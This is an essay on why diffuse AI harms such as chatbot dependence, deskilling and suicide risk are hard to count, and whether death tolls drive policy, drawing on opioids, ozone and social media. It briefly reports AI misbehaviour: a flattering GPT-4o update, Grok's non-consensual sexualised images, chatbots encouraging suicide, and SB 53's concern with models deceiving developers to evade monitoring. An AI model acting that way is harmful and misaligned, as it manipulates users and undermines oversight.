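The best-known corruption index, from the campaign group Transparency International, combines expert assessments and surveys of business people into a score from 0 to 100. Governments have used such scores to make decisions. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, has generally required countries seeking aid to score above the median for their income group on a World Bank measure of corruption.

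But experts can rate only what they notice. Brazil's score on the Transparency International index fell from 43 to 38 between 2014 and 2015, as prosecutors uncovered a large bribery scheme at the state oil company. Much of the bribery had happened years earlier, when the score was higher. An index of court quality could likewise fall because judges had started catching AI errors.

Experts may also share a mood that affects their ratings. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective signs, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence of the global decline in democracy that expert ratings showed. V-Dem researchers replied that such signs miss subtler ways of weakening a democracy. If experts had read for years that AI was ruining the courts, it would be similarly hard to tell whether they gave lower ratings because the courts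 had gotten worse or because of what they had read.

Even an accurate score can't show why an institution changed. Researchers have used democracy indices to test the claim about oil that Kulveit and colleagues rely on. In 2001 Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and concluded in 2011 that oil did not make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen then reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found a harmful effect after the 1970s, when many governments had taken control of their oil industries.

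These researchers had many decades of data on countries that had discovered oil at different times. Chatbots reached most of the world within about three years, soon after a pandemic and during a surge in inflation, so a similar study of AI would probably be even less conclusive.

One narrow failure is much easier to attribute than the decline of a whole institution. In a 2007 study of 608 Indonesian villages, the economist Benjamin Olken had engineers dig samples from newly built roads to estimate what the roads had cost. He measured missing money as the gap between these estimates and the villages' accounts. Olken had randomly chosen some villages to be told in advance that auditors would come, and the share of money missing there was about eight percentage points lower.

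A court system could introduce AI in the same way, starting with randomly chosen courthouses. Retired judges could then check a sample of rulings for errors without knowing which courthouses had used AI. The experiment would have to begin before most judges had adopted AI on their own, because after that few courthouses without it would be left for comparison.

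## Counting harm that has no event

Randomised trials like Olken's are rare, so governments mostly learn about AI harm from reports of things that have gone wrong. Each report has to describe an event, such as a model leaking customers' passwords, for which the developer can give a date and list the people affected. No one could date a change such as a million users becoming slightly worse at weighing evidence.

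### What the law counts as an incident

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful AI models and is mainly about catastrophes. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

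- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if such a catastrophe happens. They must also report a death or injury caused by loss of control or theft of a model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If lives are in imminent danger, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

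Suppose 60 people killed themselves over a year after a chatbot encouraged them to. SB 53 would probably not require a report, even though more than 50 people died, because the deaths followed 60 separate conversations and encouraging suicide is not on the law's list of conduct. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but its count will leave out nearly every harm discussed so far.

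The European Union's AI Act has a much lower threshold. Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a single death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 days after a death.

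A suicide could therefore qualify if the law covers the chatbot and the provider sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system contributed, which is the hardest part to establish. Mild dependence in a million users would not qualify, because none of them has suffered serious harm.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

To find out where such rules fail, Gomez and colleagues wrote a set of their own and tried it on ten incidents. Their eight criteria work roughly as a series of gates:

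1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is it outside the scope of the rules, as military uses often are?
3. Is it so dangerous that someone should act before anyone is hurt?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assessors treat them as one case.
5. What kind of harm did it do, and how severe was it on a scale from 1 to 5?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
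7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The rules escalated five of the ten incidents, produced a lesser alert for two and discarded three. One of the discarded incidents was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in it.

Psychological harm from chatbots was among the five only because the fourth gate let assessors group many conversations together. Even then, it scored no higher than 3 in any category of harm. Escalation normally requires a 4, and the scale had no way to combine several 3s, so the assessors probably relied on their own judgement when they decided to escalate it.

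Gomez and colleagues identify four features of existing rules that cause them to miss incidents:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm:** A developer may notice that someone has stolen its model but never learn what the thief did with it.
- **Assessing incidents one at a time:** At its peak, the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. A single image might score 2 or 3, but millions of them score 4 or 5. EU rules for banks, by contrast, require them to combine computer failures that share a root cause.
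- **Thresholds that nobody can test:** A developer can't tell from its logs whether it has infringed a fundamental right. SB 53's figure of 50 people is easier to check, but it leaves out moderate harm. The banking rules use measurable thresholds in between, such as a failure that affects 100,000 clients or lasts more than 24 hours.
- **Treating a continuing harm as an event:** Emotional dependence on chatbots has no first day and no last one.

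A standing condition is a continuing, low-level harm across a large population, with no clear start or end. A rule that depends on whether harm is happening will give the same result every day, so regulators would either be in a permanent state of alarm or ignore the problem.

The same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, and it accepts that other assessors might have classified some cases differently. The exercise is good evidence that these gaps exist, but ten cases can't show how much harm is missed because of them.

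### What the databases record

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* shows which harms reach the public databases. Of its 1,331 incidents involving children, 447 (about a third) concerned sexualised images or sexual exploitation, and only 79 concerned addiction or compulsive use. The study warns against concluding that sexualised images do more damage than dependence, because a parent can take a fake nude photograph to the police or a newspaper, while dependence rarely leaves anything to report.

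Some of the study's categories contained no incidents, including anxiety and a decline in the quality of services. The zero for anxiety is less striking because coders put 36 incidents under the similar heading of emotional distress. The zero for services is more informative. A school whose lessons have become slightly worse since it adopted an AI tutor is unlikely to make the news, and no one is legally required to report AI incidents involving children.

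A database that includes a diffuse harm may still have no good way to count it. Of the 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from an OECD monitor that gathers news stories about AI. One of its entries, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, covers the whole Danish study of psychiatric notes. The study found 38 patients whom chatbots had possibly harmed, but the monitor counts it as a single incident, as it does when a robot knocks over a child.

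The entry also overstates the evidence that chatbots caused harm. According to its AI-generated explanation, chatbot use "directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides, but the Danish researchers stressed that they had not shown a causal link. Anyone who adds up the monitor's entries will therefore count too few patients and be too confident that chatbots harmed them.

### Watching for abnormal change

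Banks have long dealt with a standing condition of their own, because some customers are always losing money to fraud. A bank doesn't treat every stolen card as a crisis. It knows roughly how much fraud to expect and raises the alarm when losses exceed a limit it has set in advance. Gomez and colleagues propose similar monitoring for AI, in three steps:

1. **Agree on categories.** OpenAI estimates how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, while Anthropic's researchers measured "disempowerment potential". The two overlap, but nobody can compare them or add them up.
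2. **Measure continuously.** The figures published so far are snapshots, and a baseline requires a series.
3. **Set a tolerance.** Companies would have to report a sudden jump above the baseline, a sustained rise, or a rate that crosses a fixed limit.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.15% of a chatbot's users show signs of emotional dependence in a normal week, and that the share rarely falls outside 0.14% to 0.16%. A regulator sets the tolerance at 0.18%. If the share rises to 0.21% after the company releases a new model, the company must report the increase, even if nobody has identified an injured person.

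Comparing against a baseline is a sensible way to notice that something has got worse, but it treats the harm already in the baseline as normal. If the chatbot has 100 million users, 0.15% of them is 150,000 people.

Slow growth can also go undetected. Suppose the share rises by 1% a month and the regulator resets the baseline every January. The share will never reach the tolerance of 20% above the baseline, yet after five years it will have risen by more than 80%. Keeping the original baseline would catch this. But over five years the company's users and classifier will also have changed, and either change could move the figure without any change in harm.

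### Testing whether one group reports more harm

Companies are not the only possible source of data. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, describe a way to learn from users' own complaints. For each group of users, their test asks whether the group files far more than its share of the reports. It chooses between two hypotheses:

- *No alarm: group's share of reports < β × group's share of users*
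- *Alarm: group's share of reports > β × group's share of users*

The number β is a multiple that the people running the test choose in advance. The updating rule in the simplest version is to add one to the group's count whenever one of its members files a report. After *t* reports, the test raises an alarm if the count is higher than:

*t × β × (group's share of users) + safety margin*

The safety margin is needed because checking after every report creates many opportunities for a false alarm by chance. The margin grows more slowly than the number of reports, so a real difference eventually exceeds it.

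For example, suppose that teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users but file 30% of the reports. We set β at 1.75, test ten groups at once and accept a 10% chance of any false alarm. The formula in the paper then gives these thresholds:

| Reports so far | Reports from teenagers | Number needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 39 |
| 200 | 60 | 66 |
| 400 | 120 | 114 |

By the 400th report, the test has raised an alarm, but teenagers may complain more readily than adults. If they file at most 1.25 times as many reports per case of harm as the average user, their risk of harm is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4 times the average. If they might file twice as many, the alarm is not evidence of extra harm.

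Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Depending on the version used, the test would have identified men aged 18 to 29 as a high-risk group after 34 to 111 reports, between February and April 2021. That is fast, but the researchers already knew that myocarditis was the side effect to look for.

The test is much less useful for harm that is spread evenly across users. If a chatbot made every user slightly lonelier, no group would file more than its share of reports, so the test would not raise an alarm however many people complained. The test also relies on people noticing they have been harmed.

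Many existing systems don't compare groups at all. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that organisations often handle complaints one by one without combining them, and that such systems seem to have had little effect beyond the individual reports.

### Public registers and lower thresholds for evidence

In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, Orben and Matias (2025) propose registers where members of the public can report harm they suspect a technology caused, as people already report polluted rivers. According to a summary from the University of Cambridge, where Orben works, they also suggest adding information about AI and other digital technologies to existing records, such as death records.

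As with the incident databases, the number of entries in such a register would rise and fall with press coverage, so it could not serve as a count of harm. Researchers could still use the register to decide what to study. The first reports of a new drug's side effects are also unreliable, but they give investigators a reason to check hospital records.

Orben and Matias also think that governments wait for too much evidence. Independent scientists can't easily show that a product causes harm without the company's data and money. Some companies withhold both, then cite the lack of proof as a reason not to act. Orben and Matias propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower threshold for starting to test a safer design while research on the harm continues. An expert panel or a group of affected people could set the threshold, and it would fall further if a company obstructed research.

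Because governments might act on false alarms, the lower threshold is for testing a change, which is much easier to reverse than a ban. If a companion app stopped begging a randomly chosen half of its users to stay, researchers might learn within weeks whether the begging affected their sleep. Such a trial would be worth running even if the earlier evidence of harm was weak.

### Why crisis referrals are a poor count

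Nearly a dozen American states now require operators of companion chatbots to detect signs of suicide or self-harm and direct users to help, such as the 988 crisis line, according to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. Most of these laws also create a new source of data by requiring operators to publish the total number of referrals or report it to a state agency.

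These totals will have a unit, a recorder and a publication date, which is more than most diffuse harms have. But a referral is an action by the chatbot, so the total depends on how well it detects crises. Suppose 10,000 users are in crisis one year and the chatbot detects 60% of them, so it makes 6,000 referrals. The next year only 8,000 are in crisis, but a better model detects 90% of them and makes 7,200 referrals, a 20% rise even though crises fell by 20%.

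Detection is weakest when people speak indirectly. Hanson describes a test in which a user mentioned wondering about death lately, without any plan, and the chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. A system that flags every dark joke makes the opposite error and will inflate the total.

Privacy law limits how much anyone can improve these figures. To detect a crisis, the operator must infer something about the user's mental health, and Washington and Connecticut restrict the use of such inferences. Vermont reasonably lets people withdraw consent to the use of sensitive data, but those who do may be the ones whose conversations would have most improved the system's detection of suicide risk. The referral totals also won't show what happened to people after they were referred.

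### The 1.5 million missing jobs

Changes in employment can be counted well even when their cause is unsettled. The unit is a job, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the numbers every month. Researchers only have to supply a baseline and a rule for attributing job losses to AI.

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that there were about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with the roughly 33.4 million that growth at the 2005 to 2019 pace would have produced. Employers never hired most of the missing workers, so those workers don't appear in any count of layoffs.

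The size of the gap depends heavily on the baseline. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, instead used the trend from 2015 to 2019, when employment in these industries grew by 1.9% a year, and put the gap at roughly 3 million. Levanon's figures imply a workforce of about 34.5 million, so the two estimates also cover somewhat different sets of jobs. But the choice of trend alone can matter a great deal. Starting from 32 million jobs, an extra half a percentage point of annual growth adds about 1.2 million to the number expected after seven years.

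A trend alone also doesn't identify a cause, because the gap includes the effects of everything that has changed since 2019. The November report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Levanon doubts that the boom explains much, because the technology and media companies best known for over-hiring account for less than a tenth of the gap, and the gap has kept widening when a temporary correction should have faded.

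That is a fair argument against one rival explanation, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause. White-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT appeared. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that this was long before AI threatened jobs more widely.

Comparing industries that use AI a lot with those that don't is more informative. In the year to June 2026, the share of job adverts for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average in industries with widespread AI use, but it hardly changed across the whole economy. This fits the idea that AI is replacing junior staff. But industries that use a lot of AI are probably also the easiest to work in from home, and Axios describes two papers that attribute young workers' difficulties to remote work.

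Comparisons between occupations give a different result. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using data on how people use Claude. Wages grew more slowly in the occupations with the most AI use, but there was no detectable effect on employment. Because the data end before 2026, the study could have missed a recent effect.

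AI could have prevented more than 1.5 million jobs. If something else had added a million white-collar jobs over the same period, AI could have prevented 2.5 million and the gap would look the same. Knowing who the sponsors are doesn't help much in interpreting the estimate. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation among the partners of RAISE US, and they have reasons both to advertise what AI can do and to play down the damage.

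### Results that arrive after the model has gone

The employment figures at least arrive quickly. Most of the evidence that could establish a cause takes much longer:

| Evidence | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Monthly count of overdose deaths | About 4 months |
| Detailed US records of suicides | Up to 16 months after the end of the year |
| The proposed study of teenagers and chatbots | 12 months of follow-up, plus time to recruit and analyse |
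| US mortgage decisions | About 2 years |
| The studies of lead and IQ | At most sites, 5 to 7 years from birth to the test |
| Cancers after a colonoscopy | Up to 10 years |

Chatbots change faster than this. OpenAI made GPT-4o the main model in ChatGPT in May 2024 and replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. A twelve-month study would have fitted between those dates only if everyone had enrolled in the first three months. Even then, participants would not have used the same product throughout, because OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-4o. In April 2025 it withdrew one update within days because the update had made the model too flattering. Matias told the University of Cambridge that research on such products can be out of date before it is finished, let alone published.

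Some findings go out of date much faster than others. An estimate of how often one model gives dangerous replies is useful only until the company replaces that model. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide by 65%, but we can infer almost nothing from that about later models.

A finding about a particular feature of a model should stay useful for longer. Kirk and colleagues varied how friendly a model was and measured how users responded. Researchers can measure the friendliness of next year's models and use the earlier results to predict their effects. The prediction might fail if those models were also far more persuasive, so researchers would need to check it with a short trial.

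Findings about how people learn will probably hold up best as models improve. In the Turkish trial, pupils with an ordinary chatbot did worse in the later exam, probably because they relied on it instead of thinking for themselves. A better model that gives answers would leave them even less reason to practise. The loss could change in size, but there is little reason to expect it to disappear unless the chatbot teaches differently.

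The release of a new model can also help researchers identify a cause. When a company switches millions of users to a new model on the same day, the timing is unrelated to their marriages or jobs. If messages about suicide rise sharply that week and no other explanation fits, the new model is the likely reason. Researchers would need the date of every model change and daily figures on outcomes, which companies could publish without revealing anyone's conversations. This method would work only for effects that appear quickly. A person who loses confidence in her own judgement over five years will have used many models in that time, and her loss of confidence won't coincide with any single change.

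## Whether counts are what brings action

Slow evidence would matter much less if governments were willing to act without it. The argument about AI assumes that governments acted on older crises at least partly because someone had counted the harm. A count is not enough to bring action if a government published a large toll for years and did little, and it is not necessary if a government acted without one. Even then, a count might make action more likely or change what kind of action follows.

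The history of lead gives some reason to doubt that counts are what brings action. In 2022, McFarland and colleagues published their national total of IQ points lost to lead, 26 years after the United States banned leaded petrol for cars.

### Overdose deaths and federal laws

American officials had a good annual count throughout the overdose crisis. CDC's *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 1999–2017* shows deaths rising every year, from 16,849 in 1999 to 70,237 in 2017. The table lists the main federal responses and the number of deaths in the last full year before each one.

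| Date | Federal response | Overdose deaths in the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | White House campaign against prescription drug abuse | 38,329 |
| July 2016 | Comprehensive Addiction and Recovery Act | 52,404 |
| December 2016 | 21st Century Cures Act | 52,404 |
| October 2017 | Declaration of a public health emergency | 63,632 |
| October 2018 | SUPPORT for Patients and Communities Act | 70,237 |

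Annual overdose deaths had already more than doubled by the time of the 2011 campaign. PBS NewsHour's *Prescription Drug Abuse Targeted as a 'Public Health Crisis'* (2011) reports that the campaign aimed to cut the abuse of some prescription drugs by 15% within five years and to reduce accidental overdose deaths. Annual overdose deaths instead rose by more than half over those five years. Nearly 569,000 people died of overdoses between 1999 and 2015, before Congress passed the first of the three laws.

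The emergency declaration did not rely on the death count either. The federal health department cited only "the consequences of the opioid crisis" and gave no number of deaths (HHS, 2017). The declaration also came with no new money, according to *Donald Trump declares opioid crisis a public health emergency* (Santhanam, 2017).

The Congressional Budget Office's *The Opioid Crisis and Recent Federal Policy Responses* (2022) cites an estimate that federal funding to address the crisis rose from $2.1 billion in the 2017 fiscal year to $6.1 billion in 2020. The death count may have contributed to this increase, because it showed that deaths had jumped by more than 11,000 in 2016, the largest annual rise in the series.

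A survey of politicians gives some support to this idea. Nelson and Purtle (2019), in *Proceedings from the 11th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, asked 475 state legislators in 2017 whether insurers should have to cover opioid treatment as fully as other care. Support was stronger in states where the opioid death rate was higher or had risen faster. But legislators in those states also meet more bereaved parents and overstretched doctors, and might be responding to them rather than to the count. Death rates were linked to support only in a comparison that did not adjust for party, ideology or gender. After adjustment, legislators who strongly believed that treatment works had about four times the odds of strongly supporting coverage. Politicians may act when they think they have a remedy, whatever the number of deaths.

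### Promises about resistant infections

The estimated toll of resistant infections is far larger, and the response has been weaker. Members of the United Nations first agreed on a declaration on resistance in 2016, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024). That was six years before the *Lancet* group published its estimates, so governments did not need those estimates to agree to it.

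World leaders used death counts to make their second declaration on antimicrobial resistance more specific. *World leaders commit to decisive action on antimicrobial resistance* (2024), from the World Organisation for Animal Health and its partners, reports that the declaration set a target of cutting the 4.95 million associated deaths a year by 10% by 2030 and called for $100 million to help start national efforts.

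Most countries now have a plan to fight antimicrobial resistance, but few have the money to carry it out. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that 173 countries have a plan, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22% have both the necessary funding and full implementation. *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) cites a draft agreement for a December meeting in Nigeria, which says that only about 10% of plans have adequate finance. Just over half of countries told WHO that they monitor antibiotic use and resistance, which means that many could not tell whether they were making progress.

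The $100 million is about $20 for each associated death in a year. American opioid funding in 2020 was 61 times the $100 million, for a small fraction of the deaths. The comparison is rough because the $100 million is seed money and leaves out what countries already spend on hospitals and clean water. Even so, the size of a count seems unlikely to be the main thing that determines the size of the response.

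The target also depends on the model behind it. The re-estimated total for 2021 is about 5% below the declaration's figure, which could look like half of the promised progress.

### Ozone and a forecast of deaths

Governments have also acted on a diffuse harm before anyone had counted its victims. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in fridges and spray cans, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, committing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

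Scientists were still arguing about the cause of the Antarctic ozone loss when the negotiators met. Research flights that month found strong evidence against CFCs, but the results came out after the signing. Nobody could have listed the people ozone loss had killed, because a skin cancer caused by extra ultraviolet light looks like any other.

But the negotiators did have numbers. Scientists could measure the thickness of the ozone layer, and they had a dose-response relation between ultraviolet light and skin cancer. EPA used these to forecast that unchecked growth in CFCs would cause more than 3 million extra deaths among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. The ozone case is therefore good evidence that governments can act before there is a death toll, but much weaker evidence that they can act without any estimate of harm.

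Phasing out CFCs was also unusually manageable because a few companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, had come to support international limits and expected to sell substitutes. Nobody has an equivalent forecast for weakened judgement, or a substitute chatbot that does the same work without the suspected harm.

### Age limits on social media

Australia went further than the ozone negotiators by acting while researchers still disagreed about whether there was a large harm to prevent. In November 2024 its parliament passed a law requiring social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The law took effect in December 2025. More than 140 academics and other specialists had signed an open letter opposing such a ban, partly because they thought it too blunt.

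By February 2026, before the results were available, Denmark, Malaysia and Spain had announced plans for similar limits, and the lower house of the French parliament had voted for a minimum age of 15.

In August 2026, Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which advises the state's legislature, found that research on social media and children was still largely inconclusive about cause and effect across whole populations. Its *AI Chatbots* (2026) cites a review of more than 80 earlier reviews and studies, which found a small negative correlation with wellbeing, though much of the research in the field was weak.

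This is probably the best precedent for action on diffuse AI harm, since the suspected effects include poor sleep, anxiety and lost attention as well as deaths. But deaths may have influenced the Australian law too, because bereaved parents were among its most prominent supporters. The precedent also doesn't show that governments were right to act. The limits may do little for most teenagers and cut off some who relied on online friends.

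### Chatbot laws after a few deaths

American states began regulating chatbots after a few widely known deaths. States Newsroom's *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* describes a September 2025 Senate hearing where two parents testified. Megan Garcia spoke about her son Sewell Setzer III, who died at 14 after becoming obsessed with a chatbot character, and Matthew Raine spoke about his son Adam, who died at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Raine told the senators he believed thousands of other teenagers could be in similar danger, but he had no count.

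In 2026 legislators in 34 states introduced around 100 chatbot bills, and governors signed 16 of them, according to JCOTS. Ten of the new laws have provisions specifically for minors. The commission found little evidence of a causal effect on whole populations, but still recommended that Virginia reintroduce legislation after two bills had stalled. It argued that the extreme harm to some users was reason enough to act, and that companies had not shown they would make their products safe voluntarily. It also wanted a law to help the state obtain the missing evidence, for example by requiring companies to report on complaints and crises.

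Sewell died in early 2024, so the states took less than two and a half years to pass these laws. Congress took much longer to act on opioids, but this comparison makes the response to chatbots look faster than it was, because Congress has yet to pass a chatbot law and many states had acted on opioids well before 2016.

The new laws also had causes other than the deaths. Chatbot use was growing quickly, and 60% of Americans in an Ipsos survey wanted government regulation to keep AI from causing harm. A White House order discouraging state AI laws exempted child safety, which gave legislators a practical reason to write bills about children. Some laws came before the hearing. There were already 20 state laws on AI and mental health by May 2025, according to a review that States Newsroom describes.

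Besides crisis referrals, most of the 2026 bills require chatbots to disclose regularly that they are not human, and many restrict manipulative features for minors. So the deaths led legislators to address some diffuse harm too, since limiting features that keep children talking could reduce dependence in users who were never suicidal. But JCOTS's list of common provisions includes nothing about weakened skill or judgement, to which no deaths have been attributed.

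Courts have also acted on individual cases, without needing a national toll. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had harmed her as a child. The jurors had to decide what had happened to her, whatever the number of similar cases. A New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading the public about safety.

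### Whether names matter more than totals

People tend to give more help to a particular person than to an anonymous group, which psychologists call the identifiable-victim effect. In the best-known experiment, published in 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people five dollars to complete a survey, then invited them to give some of the money to a charity. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, some read statistics about hunger in Africa, and some read both.

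| What people read | Average donation |
|---|---|
| Rokia's story | $2.38 |
| Statistics | $1.14 |
| Rokia's story and the statistics | $1.43 |

Adding the statistics to the story seemed to lower donations, so even a good count might not move the public to act.

Later research has found a much smaller effect, or none, from identifying a victim. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and giving help, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the Rokia experiment with 1,004 people and found no effect. Any general preference for named victims is probably small.

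These experiments also measure small donations, which are a poor guide to how legislatures work. A parent who testifies can name a company, produce the conversation and describe a change that might have saved the child, details that a national total usually lacks. The chatbot cases may have persuaded legislators mainly because they offered a plausible cause and something to change.

Overdoses test the idea that named victims are enough to bring action. *Experience of Personal Loss Due to Drug Overdose Among US Adults* estimates that 82.7 million American adults have known someone who died of an overdose. They were moderately more likely to consider addiction an important policy priority, but those who had lost a relative or close friend were not. Stigma is one possible explanation, according to the paper. That fits Lee and Feeley's finding that identifying a victim had a stronger effect when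 the victim was a child who was not to blame. That description fits a 14-year-old chatbot user better than it fits many people's view of an adult who injects heroin.

### Commitments made in 2026

Some recent AI measures followed neither a death toll nor a famous death. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. If those standards don't cover dependence or lost skill, the auditors will have little reason to look for either.

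In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve security, so that its models are harder to steal, and alignment, so that they behave as their developers intend. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. These measures address theft, misuse and loss of control, and the company did not give diffuse harm as a reason for them.

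So a company can act on a danger it has only imagined or modelled, as governments did on ozone. But the action so far has been modest. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Companies also shouldn't be expected to treat diffuse harm the same way, because a catastrophe is easy to picture and would threaten the company itself, while mild dependence may be good for business.

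### What counts still influence

A defender of counts could accept all of this and still argue that a count matters most after a government has decided to act. That argument is stronger, because the government must then decide where to spend the money. When Congress created a $1 billion opioid grant programme in 2018, it reserved 15% for the states with the highest death rates. A regulator that must compare costs with benefits also needs to estimate how many cases a rule would prevent, as EPA did for lead in petrol.

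Counts can also show when a measure has moved a problem elsewhere. In 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a prescription opioid, made its pills harder to crush. The Congressional Budget Office cites evidence that this reduced misuse of the drug but increased heroin deaths, which rose from 3,036 in 2010 to 12,989 in 2015. Without separate figures for each drug, officials might have thought the change had simply worked. If a chatbot law led teenagers to switch to products with weaker safeguards, no current figures would show it.

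Regular publication probably also helps keep attention on a problem. In 1972 the political scientist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public becomes alarmed, realises how much a solution would cost and gradually loses interest. A monthly figure gives journalists a reason to return to the subject, whereas a single death is usually news only once or twice. This effect is plausible but hard to test, and the overdose figures did not prevent a long period of weak action.

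In court, how much a count matters depends on who is suing. An injured person can rely on their own records, although population studies may help show that a product can cause the injury. More than 1,400 school districts are suing social media companies, claiming that the platforms have made teaching harder. A district has to show a burden spread across thousands of pupils, which is much closer to a diffuse harm, and the companies will ask how large that burden is. Counts can also affect how money is divided. When drug distributors and Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $26 billion over opioids, the formula for sharing it among the states was based partly on overdose deaths.

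The argument about AI is therefore weaker, but still worrying. Governments may pass a law about dependence or deskilling without a count, but they will find it harder to decide how much to spend and whom to protect first, and to tell whether the law has worked.

### Two ways to get it wrong

A count can also draw attention away from what it leaves out. As overdose deaths rose, American officials urged doctors to prescribe fewer opioids. Some doctors responded by abruptly cutting off patients who had taken the drugs for years. In 2019 the Food and Drug Administration warned that this had led to withdrawal, severe pain and suicide. The restrictions may still have saved lives overall, but officials had no monthly figure for untreated pain to compare with the one for overdose deaths.

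Chatbot policy could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a company cuts the number of suicides linked to its chatbot to almost zero, while the same chatbot leaves millions of users a little more isolated. Legislators would have an impressive result and less reason to keep asking questions. The company might even make dependence worse, for instance by training the chatbot to keep distressed users talking when they would be better off calling a friend.

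The opposite mistake is to act on a fear that nobody has measured. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Amy Orben, 2020) describes how such fears recur. A new technology spreads among children, and adults worry. Politicians then ask scientists for answers, but the scientists have no general theory, so they start over each time. By the time they have good evidence, adults are worrying about a newer technology. One of Orben's examples is a 1941 study that claimed more than half of the children in it were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film.

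In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told a Senate committee that comic books encouraged delinquency, and publishers soon adopted a strict code to head off regulation. In 2012 the historian Carol Tilley compared Wertham's published claims with his case notes and found that he had altered and exaggerated the evidence.

But some early warnings were correct. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would poison people so gradually that nearly everyone would be using it before the public noticed the harm. Nobody could have told from how strongly people felt that Henderson was right about lead and Wertham was wrong about comics.

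Orben thinks the problem is that research restarts too slowly to guide policy, and she doesn't conclude that governments should ignore these fears. The slow pace of research is also why she and Matias later proposed a lower threshold of evidence for testing safer designs. How much evidence a government needs should depend on what it would lose by being wrong. Users would lose very little if a government stopped companion apps from pleading with them to stay, even if the pleading turned out to be harmless. Banning chatbots for everyone under 16 needs much better evidence, because it would also take them away from teenagers who use them to learn or to get through a bad night.
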